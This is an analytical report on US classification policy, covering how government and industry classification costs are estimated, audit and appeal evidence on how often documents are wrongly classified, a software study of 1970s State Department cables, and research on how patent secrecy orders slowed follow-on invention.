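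Much of this spending also serves other purposes. A guard at a laboratory's gate protects its staff and equipment as well as its secrets, so agencies need a rule for deciding what to count. Under the instructions in the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates*, a copy of the standard cost form, agencies were to include a resource if they devoted at least 51 percent of it to classification. They were to leave out counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies.

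This rule can distort the total in either direction. Ten guards who each spend 40 percent of their time protecting classified rooms add nothing to the estimate, although they do the work of four full-time guards. If each spends 60 percent, all ten are counted for the work of six. An agency could therefore greatly change its reported costs by rearranging its guards' duties, even if its spending stayed the same.

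The government used a survey to estimate contractors' costs. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon office that then supervised companies holding classified material, divided these companies into five groups, estimated the cost for each group and added up the results, according to its *Supporting Statement B_ISOO Cost Collection*.

The earliest of these estimates show how much the method matters. In April 1996 ISOO reported to Congress that costs in fiscal year 1995 were an estimated $5.6 billion, with $2.7 billion for the government and $2.9 billion for industry. The industry figure came from 23 companies. An industry survey had put contractors' costs alone at $13.8 billion in 1989, which is about $17 billion in 1995 prices and nearly six times ISOO's figure for industry.

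The end of the Cold War explains some of this gap, because the Pentagon bought fewer weapons in 1995 than in 1989. But defense spending fell by much less than five-sixths, so the two estimates probably also counted different things. Contractors had an interest in showing that government security rules were expensive, and may have included guards and locks they would have paid for anyway. ISOO's sample was very small for an industry with thousands of cleared companies. Neither estimate is reliable enough to establish the true figure for the mid-1990s, which could be well above $2.9 billion.

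### The rise to $18 billion

By fiscal year 2017 the government's estimate of its own costs had reached $18.39 billion, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) puts contractors' costs at another $1.5 billion. The last column of the table below adjusts the government figures for consumer price inflation.

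| Fiscal year | Government, $ billion | Industry, $ billion | Government, $ billion in 2017 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 2005 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| 2011 | 11.36 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| 2012 | 9.77 | 1.19 | 10.4 |
| 2016 | 16.89 | 1.27 | 17.2 |
| 2017 | 18.39 | 1.5 | 18.4 |

Consumer prices rose by about 61 percent between 1995 and 2017, so inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase. After adjusting for inflation, reported government spending more than quadrupled, while reported industry spending fell by about two-thirds. Contractors' costs are unlikely to have fallen that much while the government's grew so fast. The drop more likely reflects changes in how officials surveyed companies, so adding the two columns would not give a reliable trend.

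The government figures also change abruptly. After a sharp increase in 2011, FAS noted that ISOO broke the spending into six categories but did not explain why it was growing so fast. ClearanceJobs' *Cost of Classification Goes Down So Does Number of Documents* (2013) reports that the combined cost for government and industry fell by 13 percent in 2012. Government costs then rose about 65 percent, from $9.77 billion in 2012 to $16.17 billion in 2015.

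The published cost totals omitted some of the largest producers of secrets, at least in the earlier years. The estimate of $10.17 billion for fiscal year 2010 came from 41 agencies, including the Defense Department. The National Coalition for History noted that it excluded the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also excluded the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. The government treated these agencies' security costs as classified.

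The published figure for 2010 was therefore too low, by an amount that outsiders can't calculate. The 2017 total may have covered a different set of agencies. ISOO stopped issuing a separate cost report after fiscal year 2012, just before the steepest rise, so a change in coverage could account for some of the increase.

Costs also did not follow the number of new secrets. Between 2005 and 2016, original decisions fell by 85 percent, while government spending on classification rose by nearly 80 percent after inflation. Even if both series are rough, such large movements in opposite directions suggest that most of the spending depends on other things, such as the number of people with clearances, the price of secure computers and the stock of older secrets. Dividing the 2016 cost by the number of decisions gives an average of about $300 each, but the government would not save $300 each time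 an official left an email unmarked.

### Why the recent figures are unusable

ISOO again asks agencies for several kinds of cost data each year. In its report on fiscal year 2024, it gave up on drawing firm conclusions from the data and used the cost of security clearance investigations to illustrate the problem with them.

| Fiscal year | Reported cost of clearance investigations |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
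| 2022 | about $714 million |
| 2023 | about $300 million |
| 2024 | just over $983 million |

Taken literally, these figures mean that agencies cut their spending on investigations by 80 percent in two years and then more than tripled it in one. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed or only the way agencies accounted for it. A real cut that large would have made it hard for agencies to hire or keep cleared staff, so accounting changes seem the more likely cause of at least most of the swing.

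Clearance investigations should be among the easier costs to measure, since each one is a separate job with a price. If agencies can't report them consistently, their estimates for guards, safes and computer networks are even less trustworthy. The $18.39 billion for 2017 came from the same kind of self-reporting. The totals from that period changed more smoothly from year to year, but that may be because agencies were more careful then, or only because they started each year from the previous year's answer, as the State Department apparently did with its count of 999 officials.

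ISOO has published nothing newer. It released the 2024 report to the public in September 2025 (ISOO, 2025). Larry Clark writes many of the announcements on the office's blog, and none of his posts up to about the start of September 2026 was about a report on fiscal year 2025. The last government-wide cost total is therefore nine years old.

### What fewer secrets would save

If half of all classification were needless, ending it would save less than half of the $18.39 billion annual cost, or less than about $9.2 billion a year, because security costs don't fall in proportion to the amount of material protected.

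Clearances work the same way, because a person needs one to read a single secret, and reading a thousand more doesn't raise the cost of the investigation. If an analyst's job involved ten secrets and the government declassified half of all secrets at random, the chance that all ten would become public is one in 1,024. Almost every such analyst would still need a clearance, a guarded office and a secure computer.

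A better estimate multiplies three numbers: the total cost, the share of that cost that changes with the amount of classified material, and the share of the material that is needlessly classified. No one has measured how much of the cost is fixed. If 80 percent is fixed, then 20 percent varies, and the saving is $18.39 billion × 0.2 × 0.5, or about $1.8 billion a year. This is a tenth of the reported total. The result depends heavily on both assumed shares:

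| Share of costs that is fixed | Yearly saving if a quarter is needless | Yearly saving if half is needless |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 80% | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

The calculation assumes that a needless secret costs as much to protect as a necessary one. The resulting estimate is probably too high if many needless secrets are routine emails on networks that have to exist anyway. It could be too low if needless secrets fill whole offices or vaults, because the government could stop guarding those places altogether if the secrets were declassified.

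In its comment on the 2011 figures, FAS accepted that some essential security costs are fixed regardless of how much officials classify, but argued that overclassification probably adds to costs at the margin. Over a decade, agencies can change many fixed costs as leases end, networks wear out, and vacant jobs are reviewed to see whether they still need a cleared person. The assumption that 80 percent of costs are fixed is therefore more accurate for next year's budget than for the budget ten years from now.

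Reviewing old secrets is one expense that clearly grows as they accumulate, but it is small. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in fiscal year 2024. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost about $280 million a year, or 1.5 percent of the 2017 total.

Avoiding needless classification would also cost money, because officials would have to think longer before marking a document. Five more minutes on each of the 55.2 million derivative decisions in 2016 would have taken 4.6 million hours. At an assumed $75 an hour, that is $345 million, nearly a fifth of the $1.8 billion saving. An extra hour on each of that year's 39,240 original decisions would have cost only about $3 million and could have caught some mistakes before derivative classifiers copied them.

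## How often classification is wrong

Estimates of how much classified information doesn't need to be classified run from 1 percent to 90 percent. Differences in method explain much of the spread. Some estimates are impressions that officials formed over a career. Others come from auditors who read a few hundred documents, from a panel that hears appeals, or from software trained on old diplomatic cables. The estimates also count different mistakes. A missing source list, a Secret document that should be Confidential, and a harmless memo marked Top Secret can all count toward the same "error rate".

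### What insiders have estimated

The Moynihan Commission collected several estimates that officials and congressional staff had made by the mid-1990s. ISOO thought that between 1 and 10 percent of classified documents were classified unnecessarily. In 1995 the Defense Department's inspector general called the department's process sound, implying that the problem there was small. But House staff had concluded in 1985 that about 90 percent of classification was unnecessary, and Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under Reagan, estimated that only 10 percent was legitimate.

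In 2004 the deputy under secretary of defense for counterintelligence and security told a House hearing that perhaps 50 percent of the Defense Department's information was overclassified. That figure included information classified at too high a level, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. ISOO's director told the same hearing that the amount of information classified in violation of the rules was growing.

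The 50 percent figure and ISOO's range could both be right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 classified documents should be public and another 40 should be classified one level lower. ISOO would then report that 10 percent were needlessly classified, and the Pentagon official would report that 50 percent were overclassified.

The estimates of 90 percent are too high to reconcile this way, but they may be based on a stricter standard, like the commission's, that weighs the damage from disclosure against the public benefit.

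None of these people drew a sample, so their figures have no margin of error and no one can check them. The lowest figures came from offices that ran or oversaw the system. The Pentagon official's estimate deserves more weight than the others because she was criticizing her own department, but it was still only her impression.

### Records that agencies took back

The largest audit of whether documents deserved their classification began with a complaint from a researcher, Matthew Aid. In December 2005 he wrote to the National Archives about historical records that had disappeared from its open shelves, and he later supplied 15 examples. Agencies had been going back through public records since 1999 and removing those they thought had been released by mistake. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) identified at least 25,315 such removals.

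ISOO's auditors sampled 1,353 of the records and compared them with the executive order and the agencies' declassification guides. They judged that 64 percent clearly met the standard for continued classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. The percentages varied widely among the five groups of withdrawals they sampled.

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Clearly wrong | Questionable |
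|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 8% | 18% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 32% | 18% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 0% | 2% |
| CIA, after finding copies online | 254 | 138 | 13% | 9% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 100% | 0% |

FEMA's 134 records account for about 10 of the 24 percentage points. FEMA had properly released them in 1994 and then classified them again in 2002, which the order then in force prohibited. ISOO therefore counted all of them as wrong, even those that might have contained real secrets.

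The auditors also sampled the small groups of records much more heavily than the large ones, reading every FEMA record but only about one in 44 of the Air Force's. Weighting each group by its size lowers the share that was clearly wrong to about 12 percent and raises the questionable share to about 17 percent. The well-known 24 percent is the clearly wrong share of the auditors' sample, about twice the best estimate for all the records that agencies withdrew.

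The audit was lenient in other respects. A record passed if any of the information in it clearly met the standard, so one sensitive name could justify withholding a long report. When the CIA reviewed its first batch of withdrawals from the State Department files, it proposed to withhold less than 1 percent of the records entirely, withhold parts of another 68 percent, and release the remaining 32 percent in full. It eventually withdrew all of them, along with about as many unclassified records, to hide which ones it cared about.

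The auditors also assumed that the agencies' guides were correct, so they accepted the classification of many records that the CIA had withdrawn only because the distribution list named a CIA official.

The Kennedy Library records show how much the result can depend on who judges them. ISOO's auditors found that 98 percent of their sample there met the standard for classification. But the library had sent 612 of its withdrawn records to the agencies whose information they might contain, and by the time of the audit those agencies had ruled on 269. They found that 156 of these, or 58 percent, were unclassified or could be released in full. An agency may choose to release information that still meets the standard, and the auditors may have sampled mostly records that were still awaiting a decision. Even so, a gap this large makes it hard to treat the auditors' judgments as a reliable benchmark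 for everyone else's.

Most of the records were decades old, so the audit can't separate information that never needed protection from information that no longer needed it.

FAS's *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as a snapshot of classification throughout the government. J. William Leonard, ISOO's director, took a similar view in a message ISOO attached to the results. He pointed out that trained classifiers with the latest guides had been clearly right only 64 percent of the time, and he thought the more than 3 million people who could classify derivatively faced the same difficulty.

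Leonard's argument has some force, since an employee writing an email has less time and usually less training than a reviewer at the National Archives. But someone had already judged the records safe to release, so they were probably less sensitive than the average classified document of their age, and the CIA had knowingly withdrawn some that contained no secrets. Their error rate is therefore weak evidence of how often new, sensitive documents such as war plans are wrongly classified.

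### Audits of newer documents

In its 2006 review of the Defense Department, GAO examined 111 newer documents, which five offices under the Secretary of Defense had classified since September 2003. The sample was not random, because no one knew how many classified documents the department held, and GAO warned that the results did not represent the department or even the Secretary's office.

The reviewers questioned the classification of 29 documents, or 26 percent of those they reviewed. Their most common doubt, which they raised 16 times, was whether all the information marked classified met the criteria. They also found 10 cases in which a document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently and five in which the stated reason for classification didn't match the contents.

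GAO then asked the five offices to respond, and three did, covering 17 of the 29 documents. In 13 of the 17, GAO had questioned whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed that marking. The offices agreed that the information was unclassified in five documents and should drop from Secret to Confidential in a sixth. They gave no opinion on three others.

GAO also found that 93 of the 111 documents, or 84 percent, had at least one marking error. The 111 documents had 213 errors, nearly two each. In 42 percent of the documents the classifier had not properly identified the sources, and in 25 percent the declassification instructions were wrong.

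The same 111 documents therefore yield three very different error rates. About 84 percent had faulty paperwork, but that figure does not measure needless secrecy. An outside reviewer doubted the classification of 26 percent. For about 5 percent, the office responsible conceded that some information should not have been classified at all. This last figure is a minimum, since two offices never answered and the others had little reason to volunteer mistakes.

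The 2013 inspector general reviews had similar results. At the Justice Department, inspectors found several documents with unclassified information marked as classified, and many with missing or unnecessary markings, but no sign of widespread misclassification. At the Defense Department, they found some overclassified documents and many wrongly marked emails. Both offices checked whether employees followed the rules, and neither selected documents in a way that would give a department-wide error rate.

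In fiscal year 2024 ISOO found errors in 34 percent of the 161 documents it read at five agencies, but it did not report how many were classified too high or too low.

ISOO's figure of 34 percent isn't evidence that classification has improved since GAO found errors in 84 percent of documents, because GAO looked at offices that wrote defense policy, while four of ISOO's five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified. ISOO also had trouble finding enough documents to read at these agencies, where it tries to review about 1 percent of the derivatively classified documents that each agency reports.

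### How often appeals succeed

ISCAP, the interagency panel that hears appeals when agencies refuse to release a document, disagrees with the agencies most of the time. In its first two years it released information from 81 of 96 documents, according to The Record's *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Era Documents* (1998). The table below combines later figures from ISCAP (2019) with ISOO's figures for fiscal year 2024.

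| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The panel appears to have become more willing to overrule agencies over its first two decades. FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* quoted an earlier total of 1,195 documents, and the panel had fully upheld the agency on 36 percent of them. Subtracting these from the 2019 total leaves 1,973 later documents, and the panel upheld the agency on 19 percent of those. Yearly rates vary widely because a single appeal can include many documents, so the low success rate in 2019 probably means little.

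Requesters choose which refusals to appeal, so a 75 percent success rate can overstate how often agencies wrongly classify documents. Suppose agencies refuse to release 1,000 documents and are wrong about 100 of them. Historians who know the subject appeal 30 of the 100 wrongful refusals but only 10 of the 900 correct ones. If the panel decides every case correctly, it will overturn 30 of the 40 appealed refusals, or 75 percent, although the agencies were wrong only 10 percent of the time.

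Selection can also make the panel's figures understate how often classification is wrong. By the time a case reaches the panel, the agency has already released whatever it was willing to release, so the figures leave out the most obvious mistakes.

Delay also raises the success rate of appeals. In fiscal year 2024 the panel released documents on American involvement in Laos in 1961, in an appeal with a 2014 case number. ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*, a page of announcements, reports that on August 31, 2026 the panel released 38 documents in a case numbered 2008-026. An agency could have been right to refuse a document in 2008 and still lose in 2026 because the information had since become harmless. The panel's decisions therefore measure whether a document still needs protection when the panel rules, and are weak evidence of whether it should have been classified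 originally.

The usual way of counting also records a decision against the agency when the panel releases only one paragraph of a document. In fiscal year 2024 the panel released 20 of 33 documents in full, but these made up only 140 of the 436 pages. The six documents it released in part ran to 258 pages. The totals don't include how much of those 258 pages stayed secret, which matters more than the number of documents.

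Despite these problems, the appeals are useful evidence about agencies' judgment in hard cases. The panel's members see the full document and apply the same order as the agency, and they have no obvious bias toward openness, since most come from the departments that create secrets. Yet they repeatedly decide that a refusal was at least partly wrong. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credited the panel with releasing more information from over 1,800 documents by 2015, but reported no appreciable effect on some agencies' practices.

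Cases about information in current use are rare. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided one challenge from a cleared person at the National Security Agency. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts of the information were secret.

### What software learned from a million cables

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) used software to examine nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 that the government had since released, far more than auditors and appeals panels can read. Each cable still carried its original marking, so the researchers, who included the Columbia University historian Matthew Connelly, could test whether software could predict it.

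Each cable had one of four markings. Secret and Confidential were classification levels. Limited Official Use restricted cables that were sensitive but did not qualify as classified, and the remaining cables were Unclassified. The collection contained no Top Secret cables.

The researchers gave the software only what an official would know before sending a cable, including its text, subject line, sender and recipient, the office responsible, and the codes and keywords that described the topic. The software turned each cable into a list of numbers, mostly counts of how often each of 15,000 common words appeared. After trying 12 statistical models, the researchers combined the best seven, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They trained the combined model on two-thirds of the cables and tested it on the remaining third, then repeated this until every cable had been tested once.

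The study's main result is that the software identified 90 percent of classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives. For this result, the researchers counted Limited Official Use as classified, although it was not a classification level. The 11 percent is the share of flagged cables that were Unclassified. The software wrongly flagged about 19 percent of all Unclassified cables.

The share of false alarms among flagged cables depends on how common classified cables are. Of all 1.76 million released cables, 50 percent had one of the three restrictive markings. The share was higher in the test set, at 62 percent, because the researchers had to drop many cables without keywords, and most of those were Unclassified. The next table applies the software's error rates to 1,000 typical released cables.

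| Cables the software had to find | Number per 1,000 | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, Confidential or Limited Official Use | 501 | 451 | 50 | 95 | 17% |
| Secret or Confidential only | 267 | 208 | 59 | 59 | 22% |

Under the legal definition of classified information, in the second row, the software missed more than a fifth of the classified cables, and more than a fifth of the cables it flagged were not classified. These figures somewhat overstate how well it would do on the department's daily traffic, where classified cables were rarer than in the released collection. Archivists had already thrown out most cables about visas, personnel and finances, few of which were classified. If only 10 percent of cables were classified and the error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the flagged cables would be unclassified.

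Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. When the software separated Secret cables from all the others, it was right 97 percent of the time, but it found only 62 percent of the Secret ones. Because only about 6 percent of the cables were Secret, a program that never labeled a cable Secret would have been right 94 percent of the time.

The software did best when the researchers left out cables marked Limited Official Use. It then found 92 percent of the classified cables, and 93 percent of the cables it flagged were classified. Limited Official Use had no clear definition, and officials seem to have applied it so loosely that words and topics could not reliably predict it.

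These results show that officials in the 1970s were fairly consistent, which is evidence against the claim that classification is almost random. They don't show that the officials were right. If officials had consistently marked harmless documents Secret, the software would have learned to do the same and been scored as correct. A more capable AI model trained on the same markings would have the same limitation, because the markings would be its only standard of correctness.

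The software's mistakes are better evidence of whether officials were right. Souza and colleagues looked at Unclassified cables that the software had rated most likely to be classified. Hundreds were mislabeled in the database. The text of one, a report on Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of nuclear facilities, showed that it had been Confidential. Others had arrived as Secret, but the department had forwarded them to another post as Unclassified. Many more had always been Unclassified, but experts with security clearances told the researchers that they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One described what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

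The software also labeled some classified cables as harmless. One, marked Secret, reported that the embassy in Cairo had reserved rooms for two visitors at the Mena House hotel for a week and would send someone to meet them. The researchers noted that an innocent travel booking might have been part of a sensitive mission, so the cable may not have been overclassified, even though it looks that way. Software can't determine this from the cable alone, and neither can an outside auditor.

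Souza and colleagues reported many examples of both overclassification and underclassification but did not calculate error rates. Their best-documented examples are of officials protecting too little. These are useful because audits and appeals mostly cover documents already classified, and so don't reveal secrets that officials left unprotected.

The State Department now uses AI to help decide which old cables to release. It began a trial in 2022, and by June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables this way, according to ISOO. Any such tool trained on past decisions will also learn their mistakes, unless someone first checks a good sample of those decisions.

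### The missing test

The two audits that most directly examined whether documents deserved classification suggest that between 5 and 30 percent did not. The low end is the share of GAO's documents in which officials conceded that some information was unclassified. The high end is the share of ISOO's withdrawn records whose classification was clearly wrong or questionable, after adjusting for the size of each group. This range leaves out most documents classified at too high a level, and it depends on the agencies' guides being correct. Neither audit used a representative sample of classified documents, so the true rate could lie outside it.

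A better estimate would require a random sample of classified documents and several reviewers who judged each one without seeing its marking or each other's answers. They would have to decide, as separate questions, whether the document originally needed protection, at what level, and whether it still does. Including some unclassified documents would keep the reviewers from assuming that every document was classified, and would also make it possible to measure underclassification.

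Measuring the error rate requires several reviewers, because the rate one reviewer finds may mostly reflect that person's caution. Suppose two reviewers each judge 30 percent of the documents to be needlessly classified, but agree on only half of those. Then 15 percent are needlessly classified according to both reviewers, and 45 percent according to at least one. With only one reviewer, the 30 percent would look far more certain than it is. The Moynihan Commission accepted that reasonable people may disagree about how much damage a disclosure would cause, but no one has measured how often they disagree.

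Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server as secretary of state led to an accidental version of this test. Government reviewers read the emails she had turned over and decided that 6.9 percent contained classified information that she and her aides had not treated as classified. Souza and colleagues pointed out that the reviewers were not necessarily better judges than Clinton and her aides. The reviewers also looked only at emails on an unclassified system, so they could find underclassification but not overclassification.

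The main practical obstacle is that the government has no complete list of its classified documents to sample from. A study could instead start with one system that keeps its documents, such as the State Department's archive of classified cables and emails.

The study could be small. If about 25 percent of the documents were needlessly classified, a random sample of 800 would usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of the rate reviewers would find by reading the whole archive. If three reviewers each spent half an hour on every document in the sample, they would need 1,200 hours in total, which would cost about $90,000 at $75 an hour. Hard cases would take longer, because reviewers would have to consult specialists and check what was already public. But even if the study cost ten times as much, that would be less than 0.01 percent of the $18.39 billion the government reported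 spending on classification in 2017.

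## What secrecy costs science and technology

Scientists catch many mistakes because strangers read their work. Suppose each qualified reader of a report has a 2 percent chance of noticing an error in it. If 200 people read the report, the chance that at least one notices is 98 percent. If only ten people have the clearance and the official need to read it, the chance falls to 18 percent. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy warned that secrecy limits review and criticism, letting long-accepted beliefs escape challenge.

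In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a system for aiming its warships' guns, and kept both the candidates and the selection process secret. The historian William McNeill thought it picked the worse system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. Other historians have since defended the navy's choice.

Secrecy also makes people repeat work, because a team that doesn't know a problem has been solved may spend years solving it again. Others who would have improved on the solution never see it. Some able researchers avoid secret work, since they can't build a reputation on results they can't publish.

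Most of the losses that secrecy causes in science and technology can't be measured, because no one can count the experiments that scientists would have run. The best measurements come from patents, which are dated and list the earlier patents they build on.

### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep that description secret.

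The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to defense agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An inventor who discloses the invention without permission can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

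A secrecy order lasts one year, but the defense agency can renew it any number of times. An inventor who wants it lifted can petition the patent office, which forwards the petition to that agency for a decision. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimated that the office would receive five such petitions a year, or fewer than one for every 1,000 orders in force. Most orders cover inventions made with government support, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted, and their inventors may have little reason to object.

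*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) points out that private inventors may not know why the government chose to keep their patent application secret, which makes an appeal difficult. The law allows them to seek compensation, but a House committee concluded in 1980 that this right "appears more illusory than real". They also get little warning, because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent version the public can read, from 1971, included inflatable boats, solar generators and noise devices for psychological warfare.

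The counts below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office data.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

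More secrecy orders were in force in 2024 than at the end of 1958, when there were 6,149. New orders rose nearly eightfold in four years, and the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 issued in 2024. The counts don't show whether those services made more sensitive inventions or became more cautious. In February 2026, *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), written by a patent attorney, put the number in force at 6,543.

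Not every secrecy order is a classification decision. About 100 of the new orders in 2024 covered classified technical data. Another 145 were of a milder type that controls exports but is otherwise meant to allow wide use of the invention.

Lifting a secrecy order doesn't necessarily restore what the inventor lost. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether anyone had patented the inventions released that year, the patent office had no record of any such patents. Some of the inventors may not have had time to get one.

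### Eleven thousand secret patents

During the Second World War, the patent office made about one in 25 patent applications secret. In November 1945 it released nearly all of those still secret on a single day. The release let Daniel Gross of Duke University study how secrecy had affected invention. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), published in *Management Science* in 2023, is the fullest account of the program's effects.

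Four wartime agencies reviewed the patent applications that examiners sent them. Any one agency could have an application made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could release it early. One official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe" and leave a secrecy order in place.

The office issued about 11,200 orders in all. Gross found 8,475 of the applications in archives and linked the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979 to a database of nearly 2.5 million patents. The comparison group included 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. Gross excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the government kept them secret after 1945.

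A direct comparison of secret and open patents would have misleadingly suggested that secrecy helped, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. The secret patents later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as the typical patent of the same class and year (about seven versus 4.6).

Gross instead relied on the shared release date. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months. If secrecy did harm, it should have harmed the early applications more. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same class and filing year, then checked whether the gap changed over the war.

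Among firms outside the government's wartime research program, patents kept secret longer were cited less. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The 1945 patents also received about 1.65 times as many citations, so the longer secrecy went with a loss of about 39 percent. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern.

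The loss was temporary. Inventions that had been secret for longer received fewer citations from patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded for later patents. Secrecy affected the chance of receiving one or two citations but had no detectable effect on the chance of receiving many. Inventors seem to have missed a few years of follow-on work without abandoning whole lines of research.

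Until February 1947, patents did not list the earlier patents they built on, so these counts miss some of the first follow-on inventions. As a check, Gross traced 561 new technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from patents kept secret for long periods also spread less.

Secrecy orders drove some firms out of the affected fields. Gross estimates that if half of a firm's wartime applications in a field became secret, its chance of filing any patent there in the late 1940s fell by about 14 percentage points. For small firms the drop was about 34 points. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thought this less likely because large firms would then have reacted most strongly, but they reacted less than small ones.

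The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross searched five of its product catalogs for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the difference was gone. Customers may have found substitutes, so Du Pont could have lost more than the public did.

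The orders also seem to have kept the inventions hidden. Gross tracked new words from patent titles in the full text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones, but their use then jumped. Other wartime restrictions ended around the same time and may have contributed, though words from patents that officials had considered and left open showed no similar jump in books. This is good evidence that the public did not learn of the inventions. It doesn't show what foreign spies learned, and Soviet agents obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite much tighter security.

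Secrecy orders may work less well now. They can't undo publication, and Nestor argued that a patent law that took effect in 2013 gave inventors more room to disclose an invention before applying for a patent.

### Orders under the 1951 act

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They found 2,542 patents that had been secret for a time and limited their sample to the 2,121 with American owners.

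No one can cite a patent while it is secret, so the researchers looked at the older patents that each secret invention built on. Suppose an antenna patented in 1980 leads to an improved version in 1986. If the improvement is public, other inventors may develop it further and also cite the 1980 patent. If the government makes the improvement secret, that work may never happen, and the 1980 patent should receive fewer citations after 1986.

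The study matched each of these older patents with others of the same technical class and filing year whose later improvements stayed public. The matched patents had the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order, so they had looked equally promising. Because patents at that time usually took about two years to become public anyway, the main analysis covered only orders that lasted at least three years. It compared 505 patents whose improvements became secret with 1,244 whose improvements did not.

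While the orders were in force, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations per patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues reported this as a loss of about 40 percent, relative to the average for both groups combined. Relative to the patents unaffected by secrecy, which averaged 3.72 citations, the loss was about 36 percent. Other methods gave a range of results, shown here as percentages of the combined average.

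| Method | Loss while the order was in force | Loss up to five years after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main estimate | 41% | 45% |
| Citations, model designed for counts | 29% | 33% |
| Patents with similar text | 24% | 28% |
| Citations, with closer matching | 50% | 55% |

A public patent can attract citations to older work without causing any new invention, because an inventor who reads it may copy its list of references. The test based on similar text avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who cited whom, and it still shows a loss of about a quarter.

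As another check, the researchers looked at secrecy orders that lasted less than a year and found no significant effect. These orders did not delay publication, because the patents would not have been public yet. The result makes it less likely that secret inventions simply belonged to fields already in decline.

The losses were also clear among companies that did no research for the Defense Department. Those companies had less reason to expect secrecy orders, so avoiding the patent system probably doesn't fully explain their losses. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no significant loss among inventors within 500 kilometers, but a large one among those farther away. Nearby inventors may have learned of related work through personal contacts, while distant inventors depended more on published documents.

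### What citations can't measure

Both studies found losses of roughly a quarter to a half in follow-on patents, though they covered different periods and used different methods. But the results don't show that the orders were mistakes, because a citation has no fixed dollar value and neither study estimated the military benefit of keeping an invention from an enemy. Keeping one invention secret could justify losing many improvements to antennas if it delayed a rival's weapon by several years.

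The researchers also could not tell necessary orders from needless ones, so their results don't reveal how much of the loss came from overclassification.

The peacetime study covers only inventions that the government eventually released, after about four years on average. Many orders last much longer. In fiscal year 2024 agencies lifted 40 secrecy orders and left 6,471 in force. At that rate, lifting them all would take about 160 years. Two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Orders that last for decades could do more damage than the ones in the study, or they could do less if they cover inventions that few civilians would have used.

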